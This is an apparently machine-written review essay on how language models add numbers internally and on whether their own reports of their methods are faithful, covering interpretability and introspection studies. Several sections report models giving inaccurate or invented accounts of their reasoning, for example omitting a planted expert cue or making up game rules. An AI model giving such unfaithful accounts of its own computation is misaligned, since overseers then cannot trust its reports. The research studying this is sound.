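$$\mathrm{helix}(a)=C\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big]^{\top},\qquad T=2,5,10,100$$

The matrix *C* translates these positions into activations. The model adds by rotating the positions of the two numbers to get the position of their sum, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36 + 59, the circle with ten places turns by 6 and then by 9, which lands on 5. The circle with a hundred places turns by 36 and then by 59, which lands on 95. This gives the tens digit without carrying or separately adding the 3 and the 5.

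Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this mainly in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They replaced the activations for the first number with the helix that fitted them best, and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer in a prompt that originally contained a different number. The helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the curve's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

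The evidence for rotation is less direct. Activations at the last token closely fit a helix for the sum, which Kantamneni and Tegmark consider compelling evidence for the Clock algorithm. But a network could also produce that helix by looking up sums such as 6 + 9 in a table.

These two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even sums looks like a simple rule when studied alone but like part of a circle when studied with other neurons. Ameisen and colleagues regard Haiku's features as roughly a high-precision and a low-precision version of the circles. They also found features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as those starting with 95, and these features don't fit any circle. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which discusses what it means for a model to understand something, similarly describes the shared adding mechanism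 from the months study as several parallel computations, each ambiguous alone, that together give one answer.

The disagreement is partly about whether such a collection counts as an algorithm. We don't have to settle that to judge a model's report that it carried, because neither account includes a carry. The features also don't seem to be a by-product of Anthropic's substitute model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of features, for the ones digit and the tens digit of a sum, among the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

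### One group of neurons for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose that models work out each digit of the answer separately. They looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B whose activity depended on the digits in one column, then swapped those neurons' activations between sums. In their example, replacing the activations of the ones-column neurons in 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773 should give 573, with only the last digit taken from the second sum.

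In 200 pairs of sums, such swaps changed the answer to exactly the predicted number 51 percent of the time for the ones digit, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In the much larger Llama-3-70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. The groups therefore have a fairly specific effect on the digits but don't fully control them.

None of those sums involved a carry, so Baeumel and colleagues also tested sources that did. They put the ones group from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231. The ones in the source add up to 12, so if the group also supplied the carry, the answer would be 582. The swap favoured 572. They conclude that the model probably handles carries somewhere else.

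This result doesn't fit the simple two-path method either. If the estimate is near 578, the nearest number ending in 2 is 582, not 572. Llama-3-8B therefore seems to determine its tens digit more independently of the last digit than Haiku does. It still gets sums with carries right, so something must adjust the tens digit when the ones add up to 10 or more. That could be a separate carry or a rule based on the approximate size of the sum.

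Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the rules found by Nikankin and colleagues may be parts of these groups. For instance, they found a neuron for even results in the ones group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They checked only a small number of selected neurons, but the findings make the two accounts look compatible.

### Where the adding happens

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested where a model does its calculation. They prevented the tokens in Llama-3-8B from sharing information about the specific numbers for nearly half of its layers. They then let the last token collect information from the others for just two layers, and made it finish the calculation alone. The restricted model correctly answered 99.5 percent of the three-number sums that the full model got right, and 85.4 percent of the two-number sums.

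The model evidently doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier token and pass the total along. A report that it added them before reading the third would therefore be doubtful. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model carries digits. Once both numbers have reached the last token, the remaining layers could add them by carrying, rotating circles or combining simple rules.

### Small networks that do carry

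Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained small networks of this general type to add three-digit numbers and found that different parts of them carry out different steps of the school method. In the two-layer networks, the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. Attention in the second layer decides which columns need a carried 1, and the final part of that layer adds it.

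Removing that final part produced the expected errors. Where a 1 should have been carried into the hundreds, the networks got that digit right only 14 percent of the time, and adding 1 to the digit they gave corrected the other 86 percent. Sums without carries stayed at least 90 percent accurate in every column. Comparable evidence for Haiku's report would be a part whose removal changed its answer from 95 to 85 but didn't affect sums without a carry, such as 32 + 54.

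Other small networks carry in less familiar ways. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a network, trained on five-digit sums, that works out each digit of the answer one step before writing it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) covers 46 networks, many of them more than 99.999 percent accurate, that work from left to right. They find whether each column produces a carry, then combine these results to account for carries that pass through several columns. A report that such a network carried would be accurate, unless it also said that the network started with the ones.

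Training data probably explains much of the difference between the 46 networks and large language models. The researchers deliberately trained the networks on sums with long chains of carries, which earlier versions had got wrong. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small network trained on multiplication that represents carries explicitly when the format puts a blank space before each digit of the answer. According to that study, this result doesn't contradict the findings on large models, because the large models' training data never forced them to carry systematically.

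Kruthoff also looked for carrying in three language models with seven billion parameters. In Llemma, a model trained for mathematics, switching off two attention heads lowered accuracy on four-digit sums from 87 to 30 percent, and some layers separated sums that needed a carried 1 from those that didn't. Kruthoff calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because the two heads may just move digits to where the model needs them, and the model may not use that separation to compute its answer.

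### Which accounts would refute a report of carrying?

| Account | Source of the 9 in 95 | If true of the model, a report of carrying is |
|---|---|---|
| Two paths | The estimate and the last digit | False |
| Many small rules | Overlapping rules about ranges and remainders | False, unless some rules together act as a carry |
| Rotating circles | The circle with a hundred places | False |
| A group for each digit | The tens group and an unknown source of carries | Undecided |
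| Adding at the last token | Not specified | Undecided |
| Learned carrying | The 3, the 5 and a carried 1 | True, at least about the carry |

Of the accounts of large models, the digit-by-digit one is closest to what Haiku said, because it includes a separate calculation for the tens. To test whether a report of carrying was true of Llama, researchers would have to find what adjusts the tens digit when the ones digits add up to more than 9. A mechanism that responds to the ones sum and adds 1 would support the report, while one that responds to the size of the whole sum would count against it.

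The evidence for carries in large models is also more mixed than most of the table suggests. Wen and colleagues found that activations in Qwen3-4B form a cluster for each digit of the answer, and that within each cluster they separate according to the carry. This is a reason not to conclude from Haiku's graph that no language model represents carries, though it doesn't show that Qwen3-4B carries the way a schoolchild does.

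### What an attribution graph can miss

The substitute model is the most obvious source of error. The substitute for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude easy predictions. Adding the error nodes makes the output match exactly on the prompt under study, but the substitute may still reach that output in a different way.

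Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the substitute matches the real model by making the same changes in both. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable about the effect of one feature on the next than about a long chain of steps. The best check on a graph is an intervention that changes the real model's answer.

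Graphs also show only active features. Suppose a model had a "no carry" feature that lowered the tens digit by 1, and this feature was inactive for 36 + 59. The carry would then affect the answer without appearing in the graph. Comparing the graph with one for a similar sum without a carry, such as 36 + 53, might reveal the feature.

Because the graph holds attention fixed, it leaves out another kind of step. When Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct. This matters for carrying too, because Kruthoff's small networks use attention to determine where a carried 1 is needed. A graph of such a network could show the 1 being added but not how the network determined where to add it, and Haiku's graph for addition shows neither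 step.

People can misread even an accurate graph if they label its features incorrectly. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a 6 + 9 feature responded to any sum ending in 5, because they had judged it from examples of ordinary text. They found the mistake only because they could test every sum of two numbers below 100. No such complete test exists for a report about, say, why a model recommended a treatment.

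### One prompt, one model, one way of writing numbers

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The evidence for addition covers more than a single prompt, because Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections between features across the 10,000 sums and found the same general structure. For example, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from 7 + 8 as well as 6 + 9.

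Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) suggest that a model may still handle harder sums differently from easy ones. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, they followed the answer through the 44 layers of the open model GPT-NeoX-20B. The right answer emerged as early as layer 26 for sums up to 99, but only around layers 35 to 40 for larger ones. The model might also just need more layers to apply the same method to larger sums.

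The wording of a problem seems to matter less. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared bare sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models, and found that many of the same neurons were important in all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97 percent of the failures. Copying activations from the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. But the successful run used the same numbers, so its late layers may already have held the answer. The result shows that the formats share the neurons that produce the answer, but it is weaker evidence that they share the whole method.

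How a model splits numbers into tokens can change what it has to compute in each forward pass. Llama-3 has to work out all three digits of 578 in a single pass, whereas Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time and can leave the 7 and the 8 for later passes. In the pass where Gemma produces the first digit, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a smaller and shorter-lived one for the tens, and none for the ones. A report that Gemma began with the ones would be hard to reconcile with this finding, while the same report from Llama would need a different test.

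## Whether the report draws on the computation it describes

Suppose tests show that a model adds 36 and 59 by carrying, and the model reports that it carried. The report is faithful, but perhaps only by luck, because the model may be imitating the way people explain addition. It would then report carrying whichever method it used, so its report, like the answer 95, would not be evidence of the method.

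To find out whether a report depends on the method, a tester has to change the method and see whether the report changes with it. The dependence can be written as

$$G=P(\text{reports carrying}\mid do(\text{carrying}))-P(\text{reports carrying}\mid do(\text{two paths}))$$

where *do* means that the tester sets the method by intervening on the model. A model that always reports carrying scores 0, even if it does carry and is therefore right every time. A model whose report always follows its method scores 1.

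The test has to change the method while keeping the question and answer the same. If the question changes, a model could report a carry for 36 + 59 and none for 32 + 54 just by looking at the digits. Researchers know of no way to switch Haiku between methods, so most of the evidence comes from simpler cases in which they plant a thought or a hint and ask the model about it.

### What a report needs besides being true

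*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out criteria for when a model's description of its internal state counts as introspective. The description must be accurate. It must also be *grounded*, meaning that it causally depends on the state it describes and would change if that state changed. For example, a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it may just be repeating what it learned in training.

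The influence must also be internal, so a model that infers its state by reading its own earlier output doesn't meet this criterion. Finally, the model must represent that it is in that state before saying so. If researchers stimulate the pattern for "love" and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the stimulation may only have made that word more likely. Lindsey's experiments don't test this last criterion directly.

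The first three criteria separate several kinds of report about a carry:

| Case | Accurate | Grounded | Internal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku's report about 36 + 59 | No | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| A model carries, but would report carrying anyway | Yes | No | No |
| A model writes down a carry, uses it and later reports it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model carries silently, and would report another method if it had used one | Yes | Yes | Yes |

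The third case would satisfy most users, since the model's account is true and has a good basis. But a model that answers in one word has no written carry to consult, so a report of its method can be grounded only if it draws on the model's internal states.

Lindsey tested for such a route by adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. When the pattern was for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 said it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection at the start of its reply, before it had written any text that could have revealed the pattern. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that the other details in their replies may be invented.

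Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more closely on after-the-fact reports. The researchers put the out-of-place word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked about it, and the model called the word an accident. When they also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional, so its later account evidently drew on those earlier activations. This is good evidence that a model can use its past activations to judge whether it meant to say a word, but it doesn't show that a model can recall how it calculated a sum.

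### A planted reason for a wrong answer

Eftekharizadeh tested whether explanations reuse the computation that produced an answer, in a setting where the cause of the answer is known. The questions were multiple-choice and came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Eftekharizadeh put the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" before each question, and X was always wrong.

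Each model answered all 2,116 questions with and without this cue. The cue raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the increase was 29.7 points.

The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Three of the four credited the expert in at most 1.8 percent of their explanations, and Qwen3-8B did so in 6.4 percent. Eftekharizadeh checked these rates by hand. A search through 8,464 explanations for missed mentions found only eight, and the length limit had cut off seven of them just before the relevant word.

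The explanations leave out an important cause. But a model could use the cue in writing its explanation without mentioning it, so the text alone can't show whether it did. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models as they wrote their explanations. The answer stayed fixed at X while the cue changed to name a different wrong option, so any effect of the change had to be on the explanation.

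### Three kinds of internal evidence and their controls

One kind of evidence is that a few components account for most of the cue's effect. Eftekharizadeh ranked the components of Qwen3-1.7B by how much of the effect each accounts for. In earlier work with a different cue, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91 percent of the effect on the *answer*, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers.

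For the explanation, the ratio at first looked nearly as good, at 2.42, but it fell to 1.85 on a separate set of questions, below the required 2. The comparison with random components had to hold on this second set because some components matter for any fluent text, whatever the cue says. The effect was also only 0.57 times its own spread, and the standard was again 2.

Another approach is to copy activations from the pass that produced the answer into the pass that begins the explanation. If the explanation uses the cue, activations from a run with a different cue should have a different effect. Eftekharizadeh measured effects on this scale:

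$$\Delta=\frac{\langle p^*-p,\;u\rangle}{\langle p'-p,\;u\rangle}$$

Here *p* is the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation, *p*\* is those probabilities after the intervention, and *p′* is those probabilities after changing the cue itself. The vector *u* holds the changes in log probability caused by changing the cue, so a score of 1 means that the intervention moved the probabilities as far in the direction of *u* as changing the cue did.

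Copying activations from a run with the original cue gave an effect of 0.194, and the control, which copied activations from a run with the other cue, gave 0.189. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the cue named. It came from a misalignment that had put activations for the cue's words at the positions of other words.

After Eftekharizadeh corrected this with a neutral sentence of the same length, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with a margin of error from −0.041 to 0.022. Activations from a cue naming an option that didn't exist had a general effect about ten times as large as that of activations from the properly aligned runs, again with no sign that the named option mattered. Anyone who copied activations without comparing two cues could easily have mistaken this general effect for reuse.

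The main test used a direction in the activations that encodes the cue. Eftekharizadeh recorded the activations at the point where the model gives its answer, once with each cue, and subtracted one set from the other to remove whatever was specific to the question. Eftekharizadeh then used these differences to estimate a direction for each pair of options, such as B and D. The estimates accounted for 94 to 97 percent of the variation in new questions, so the models did encode which option the cue named.

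Eftekharizadeh then either erased the part of the activations along this direction or replaced it with its value under the other cue, and did the same for two control directions. One was random but matched how the activations normally vary. The other was fitted the same way as the original direction, but with the option labels scrambled.

The strongest effect came from erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B. It was just 0.28 percent as large as the effect of really changing the cue, but it clearly exceeded the effect of the random direction in all three repeats. The scrambled direction, however, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of it. The standard, fixed in advance, was

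$$R=\frac{|\text{effect of the control}|}{|\text{effect of the cue direction}|}<0.5$$

with the whole 95 percent margin of error below one half. Llama failed, although the scrambled edits were about the same size as the real ones. With only the random control, the result would have looked like a success.

The scrambled control may be too strict. Its labels are wrong, but its directions still come from real differences between cues, so they may partly encode the model's information about the cue. Erasing one could remove information the explanation depends on. Eftekharizadeh treats the comparison as a stress test and acknowledges that scrambling also changes which pairs of options the procedure compares. Even so, the result means the effect isn't good evidence for this particular direction.

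The two Qwen models failed for other reasons. In Qwen3-1.7B, the cue direction had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the cue direction had a statistically detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of a real cue change and didn't pass the test against the controls.

*Don't Ask* (2026), which had models rate their own internal states with a number, shows why such controls matter. Pushing the activations along emotional directions shifted the ratings as expected, but the ratings weren't specific to the state in question. A carry report could fail in the same way if almost any disturbance of the calculation made the model describe its method differently.

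### The result that passed

Llama-3.2-1B met the standard when Eftekharizadeh replaced the value along the cue direction with its value under the other cue. The effect, 0.00047, exceeded both controls in all three repeats. But the replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, so the size of the edit could explain its larger effect, whatever the direction encodes.

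A second difficulty is that changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, because the answer stayed at X. The model might have responded to the disagreement rather than to the option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass along with both alternative explanations, and did not change the standard after seeing the result.

Results from the same model also show why it helps to fix the analysis in advance. On a preliminary set of about 60 questions, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018, with a margin of error that excluded zero. On the main set of 340, the effect was −0.0006, and the margin included zero.

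### Why failure doesn't mean absence

The explanations may still use the cue despite these failures. The main test changed one direction at one position, in the layer where the cue was easiest to read. That was layer 2 or 3, close to the input words, and the model may use the information in much later layers. It may also encode the cue in a form that no single direction captures. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes that access to the cue is "not established" for the routes tested.

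The cue also remained in the prompt during the explanation. A model could reread it then without using anything it had computed while answering, and an edit at the answer's position would not affect this. Haiku's report has the same problem, since the question about 36 + 59 is still in the prompt when the explanation begins.

The models sometimes defended a choice they hadn't made, because a model that resisted the cue was still asked why it had chosen X. A test of the carry report should use only answers the model gave.

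*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares the components behind a model's behaviour with those behind its description of that behaviour. If both depend on the same components, that is some evidence that the description draws on the computation that produced the behaviour. When researchers trained models to have particular preferences, the models began to report those preferences accurately much later in training than they acquired them. This suggests that learning a behaviour doesn't immediately give a model the ability to describe it.

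### Concepts shared by the written steps and the direct answer

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result for chains of thought. They had five open models, with up to nine billion parameters each, answer questions in school maths, logic and science, first directly and then after written reasoning.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features much like those in an attribution graph. At the position of the answer, they listed the features that were active in both runs. They then removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how much the probability of its answer fell:

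$$\Delta p=P(\hat y\mid \mathbf r)-P(\hat y\mid \mathbf r')$$

Here *ŷ* is the answer, **r** is the original activations and **r**′ is the activations without the shared features.

Removing the shared features usually lowered the probability much more than removing the same number of other active features, which had almost no effect. This result held when the researchers matched the size of the edits, so edit size does not explain it. On the logic questions, removing the shared features from Qwen3-8B caused 96 percent of the drop caused by removing every active feature. The amount of overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap were only about 8 percent more likely than cases in general to show an above-median effect.

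This shows that direct answers depend on features that are also active after written reasoning, but not that the written steps describe how the model reached the direct answer. If Haiku wrote out a carry before answering 95, that run and the direct run would probably both contain features for 95 or for sums ending in 5. Removing those features would damage the direct answer whichever method had produced it.

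Wang and colleagues report checking whether the shared features merely encode the answer. But two different methods can also share a feature that represents part of the problem. They studied only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed, and only the features at the answer position. They also found that some important shared features matched nothing in the written text, and that some of the text matched none of the most active features. To support a model's report that it carried a digit, the test would have to find a shared feature that acts as the carry.

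### Training a model to explain itself

If models don't give grounded reports by default, training might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on three kinds of question about internal processing. They took the correct answers from experiments on the model, so the training didn't depend on what people usually write about how they think:

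- *Which inputs activate this feature?* The training labels were descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database that uses automated methods to describe features.
- *How would the output change if this activation were replaced?* The researchers made the replacement and recorded the result. In one example, they took activations from a sentence about Rome and put them into one about Paris, to see whether the model would name Italy instead of France.
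- *How would the answer change without this hint?* They ran the model on a multiple-choice question with and without a hint such as "The answer is B".

They compared a model trained to explain itself with a different model trained on the same explanations. The first row below gives similarity to the reference description, on a scale to 100, and the others give the percentage of exactly correct explanations:

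| Explanation | Trained on itself | Other model, trained | Itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Replaced activations in Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Replaced activations in Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removed hints in Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Removed hints in Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Training made a very large difference, and in every comparison the models explained themselves better than the other model explained them. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have *privileged access*, meaning they can use information about their own internals that other models can't use as well.

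The advantage extends to a closely related model, Llama-3-8B, which scored 77.0 when explaining the features of Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's format. Models whose activations resemble the target's seem to explain it better. The explaining model also changes during training while the target stays fixed, so strictly speaking, even a model's explanations of itself are about an earlier version.

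Much of the performance on replaced activations didn't require seeing the activation. When the researchers withheld it, Qwen's score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still above the other model's 54.1. Qwen may have done well partly by completing the sentence itself, since its completions resemble those of the Qwen model it was explaining. A model could predict the effect of removing a hint the same way, by working out what it would answer without the hint.

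Working out 36 + 59 again would only give a model the answer, 95, and not the method it used to add. Predicting its own answers is therefore a different skill from describing how it reached them.

Each question in the three tasks concerns a single feature, replacement or hint, so the results don't show that a model could learn to report a calculation with several ordered steps. Researchers could take correct labels for addition from attribution graphs or swaps. But if every label were the same, such as "I combined an estimate with the last digit", the model could memorise that sentence. Its report would then be true but no better grounded in the computation than the textbook one. The examples would have to include sums that the model solves in different ways, with questions whose wording doesn't reveal the method.

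### Could an outsider have given the same report?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that much of the evidence for introspection has simpler explanations. They set two conditions. The task must require privileged access, so that nobody could solve it from the input alone, and the report must come from a representation *about* the model's internal state, which they call second-order computation.

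Singh and colleagues first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model learned from examples to predict labels derived from its own activations. The inputs were short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her, and the labels also tended to match the meaning of the sentences. When Singh and colleagues broke that match, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label. For another set of labels, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model.

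They found the same problem in a test of whether models can report conflicts between a prompt and their stored knowledge. A classifier given only the names involved, such as France and Rome, predicted one set of labels for Gemma-3-27B with 57 percent accuracy, compared with 48 percent for the model itself.

The input doesn't reveal injected thoughts, so a correct report of one is stronger evidence that the model draws on its computation. Singh and colleagues asked whether models detect the injection itself or just notice that something is unusual. They added a condition where the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without changing its activations directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which could tell injections from normal runs, often reported an injection in this condition too.

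That mistake is partly excusable, because the models could only answer that there was an injection or that nothing unusual had happened. A fairer test added the answer "the prompt was manipulated". On that test, Llama's accuracy was close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. These results weaken the case for introspection in open models. They don't settle the question for Claude Opus 4.1, whose internals the researchers couldn't access. The researchers also say that models may still have the ability.

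For procedure reports, the first condition matters more than the second. A report that reliably changed with the method would be useful evidence even if the model had no separate representation of itself using that method. But a report of carrying easily fails the first condition, because anyone who sees 36 + 59 answered with 95 can guess that the model carried. A tester should therefore show the same exchange to another model and ask it to guess the method. If that guess is just as accurate, Haiku's report adds nothing to what an outsider could supply.

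Studies that make this kind of comparison disagree. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations had a small advantage in predicting their answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how their own behaviour would change, and found no advantage over training each on the other's behaviour. Li and colleagues used nearly the same models, so the difference in results may come from the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites a finding that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (which controls how random their output is) than that of other models.

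*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) comes closest to asking a model directly about its computation. It changed one internal part of a model while the model answered an ordinary test question, then asked the model what had changed. It left the model unchanged in some runs, to catch models that always report a change, and showed a copy of the model only the visible text. In more than 78,000 measurements, none of the eight open models reported the changes well enough to count as detecting them. The largest had 15 billion parameters, so bigger models might do better.

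There is also evidence that training can produce reports that follow a model's behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models were trained on fixed explanations of their behaviour while that behaviour drifted. The explanations they gave matched the new behaviour better than the training explanations did. This is hard to explain as memorisation, but it concerns what the models do rather than the steps they take to do it.

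Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, use the term *causal bypass* for a report that relies on something correlated with the internal state but not on the state itself. They found that ordinary training on correct reports led to causal bypass. When they changed the model's internal values and trained it to report the changed ones, its reports became more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data. For addition, researchers could similarly change the model's method while keeping the question and answer the same, and reward only reports that matched the change.

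## Checking the tests on models whose procedure is known

Any test for false reports will miss some and wrongly flag some true ones. To measure how often each error occurs, a tester needs models whose actual procedure is known, so that their reports can be checked against it.

Cases where a model's procedure is known are scarce. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detectors of unfaithful reasoning, notes that nobody can directly observe whether a chain of thought is faithful. Researchers estimate faithfulness either by building cases in which they control what causes the answer or by asking experts to judge the text.

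### Networks built from a program

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network that language models use. The program fixes every step, so the network's procedure is known. In principle, a tester could compile one network that adds by carrying and another that combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit, then check whether probes, swaps or graphs tell them apart.

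Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, and that no two features share a direction. A method that works on such a network may fail on a trained one.

A newer example has the same drawback. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Two models independently translated the network into Python programs, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both translations matched Astra's description of the network's design, in which some units predict where the ball will land and others move the paddle there. This is a rare case in which a model's report of a procedure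 was confirmed, but the report described a network Astra designed, not Astra's own computation. The network used about 4 percent of its weights, while one trained on the same game used nearly all of them.

Gupta and colleagues tried to make realistic networks whose procedure was known with certainty. They trained new networks to give the same answers as a known program and to respond to interchange interventions as the program would. With this training alone, a network can pass every intervention on the part meant to do the calculation while other parts also influence the answer, as in their example of a network that correctly computes 3*x* + 2. They therefore intervened on the remaining parts too, and penalised the network whenever that changed its output. Their collection contains 86 small networks, and they trained the main ones until both kinds of intervention gave the right result every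 time on separate test inputs.

Tests on these networks showed that one automatic method for finding the important components was clearly better than another, which an earlier comparison had left much less certain. The networks are less suitable for validating swaps, because their training guarantees that swaps at the right place succeed. The training method also doesn't always work. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 more programs and kept only the 8 networks that passed their check.

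These small networks can't describe themselves in words, so the tester has to supply the reports, for instance by writing one true description of each network and one false description of a method that would give the same answers. A good test should identify the true description. This task is very similar to the problem with Haiku's report, but success on it wouldn't show whether the test works as well on a large language model.

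### A calculator inside a language model

Recent work on compiling programs into full language models could supply models with a known procedure that can also answer questions in words. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added circuits for exact arithmetic to two existing models without further training. On six-digit problems, Granite 4.2 3B reached 99.17 percent accuracy and Qwen 3.5 4B reached 100 percent.

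A tester could ask such a model how it added two numbers and compare its reply with the circuit's design. The model would probably describe carrying, as Haiku did. But Sah's design keeps the circuit's values separate from those the rest of the model uses, so a correct description would be correct only by chance, and a test of whether reports draw on the computation should reject it.

A more flexible version would put a whole processor inside the model. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes one called Qwenputer, which was compiled into Qwen3.5-4B. A processor could run a carrying program in one trial and a two-path program in the next, so a tester could change the method while keeping the question and answer the same. Nobody can yet do this with Haiku. The program would have to stay out of the text the model reads, or the model could just describe the program it saw.

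### A lookup with an unstated subtraction

It is easier to train an ordinary language model on a task that seems to require a particular step, without telling it what the step is. Ryd (2026), in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The models learned four tasks by giving answers alone, with no written reasoning:

| Task | What the model produced | What it had to learn |
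|---|---|---|
| Sorting | A list of 4 to 8 numbers in order | The order is from smallest to largest |
| Table lookup | A colour for two Greek letters | Subtract one letter's number from the other's |
| Hot Square Capture | A move on a 4 × 4 board | A piece can capture only from certain squares |
| Chess | The first move of a puzzle's solution | Which move is best |

In the lookup, one table gives a number for each letter and another gives a colour for each number. If alpha is 9 and beta is 4, the model has to find the colour for 5. The instructions never mention subtraction, and the tables change every time, so the model can't memorise the colours. In Hot Square Capture, a game invented for the study, a square is "hot" if its column and row numbers add up to an even number. A player wins by capturing the opponent's only piece, which is possible only from a hot square.

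After a model answered, Ryd asked it to justify its choice. Except in the chess task, Ryd also asked it to explain the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the correct rules, judged the replies.

Training improved the models' accuracy on all four tasks, but their explanations of chess and Hot Square Capture showed no matching improvement. The models typically invented reasons, for example that a Hot Square Capture move was allowed whenever a hot square lay between the two pieces and the destination was an "empty piece". On chess, Llama's reasons were made up, barely readable, and identified the pieces only by their squares, while gpt-oss-20b became worse at writing clearly about chess. Ryd concludes that the models couldn't give a correct reason for their answers, though sorting was a partial exception.

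Both models could explain the sorting rule, though unreliably. One explanation that Ryd counts as wrong was that the model ordered the elements by length and then alphabetically. That method is answer-equivalent to sorting by size for whole numbers from 1 to 100, and so for every list in the study. For example, 7 comes before 23 because it is shorter, and 23 comes before 31 because 2 comes before 3. The answers therefore can't show that the explanation is false, and a network that reads numbers as text might conceivably work that way.

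The lookup has a similar weakness. Ryd chose it because the difference between the two numbers seemed to be a necessary intermediate value. But a model could instead add each number in the second table to the smaller of the two until one of the sums equalled the larger, which would find the right colour without subtraction. The task constrains the steps less than it constrains how the answer depends on the two numbers, and Ryd acknowledges that the assumption about the models' reasoning could be wrong.

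Ryd also trained both models on Hot Square Capture while letting them reason in writing before each move. They learned to play but still didn't state the correct rules. Llama, which had at first said it didn't know the game, began to give incorrect rules. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, kept saying it didn't know the rules, even in the reasoning it wrote while playing.

### How often would the model have guessed?

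The most useful result came from a variant of the lookup in which the model had to add the two numbers. After training, the model stated this rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time, but Ryd found that it had guessed the rule about as often before any training. Its correct statements therefore don't show that it could describe what it had learned.

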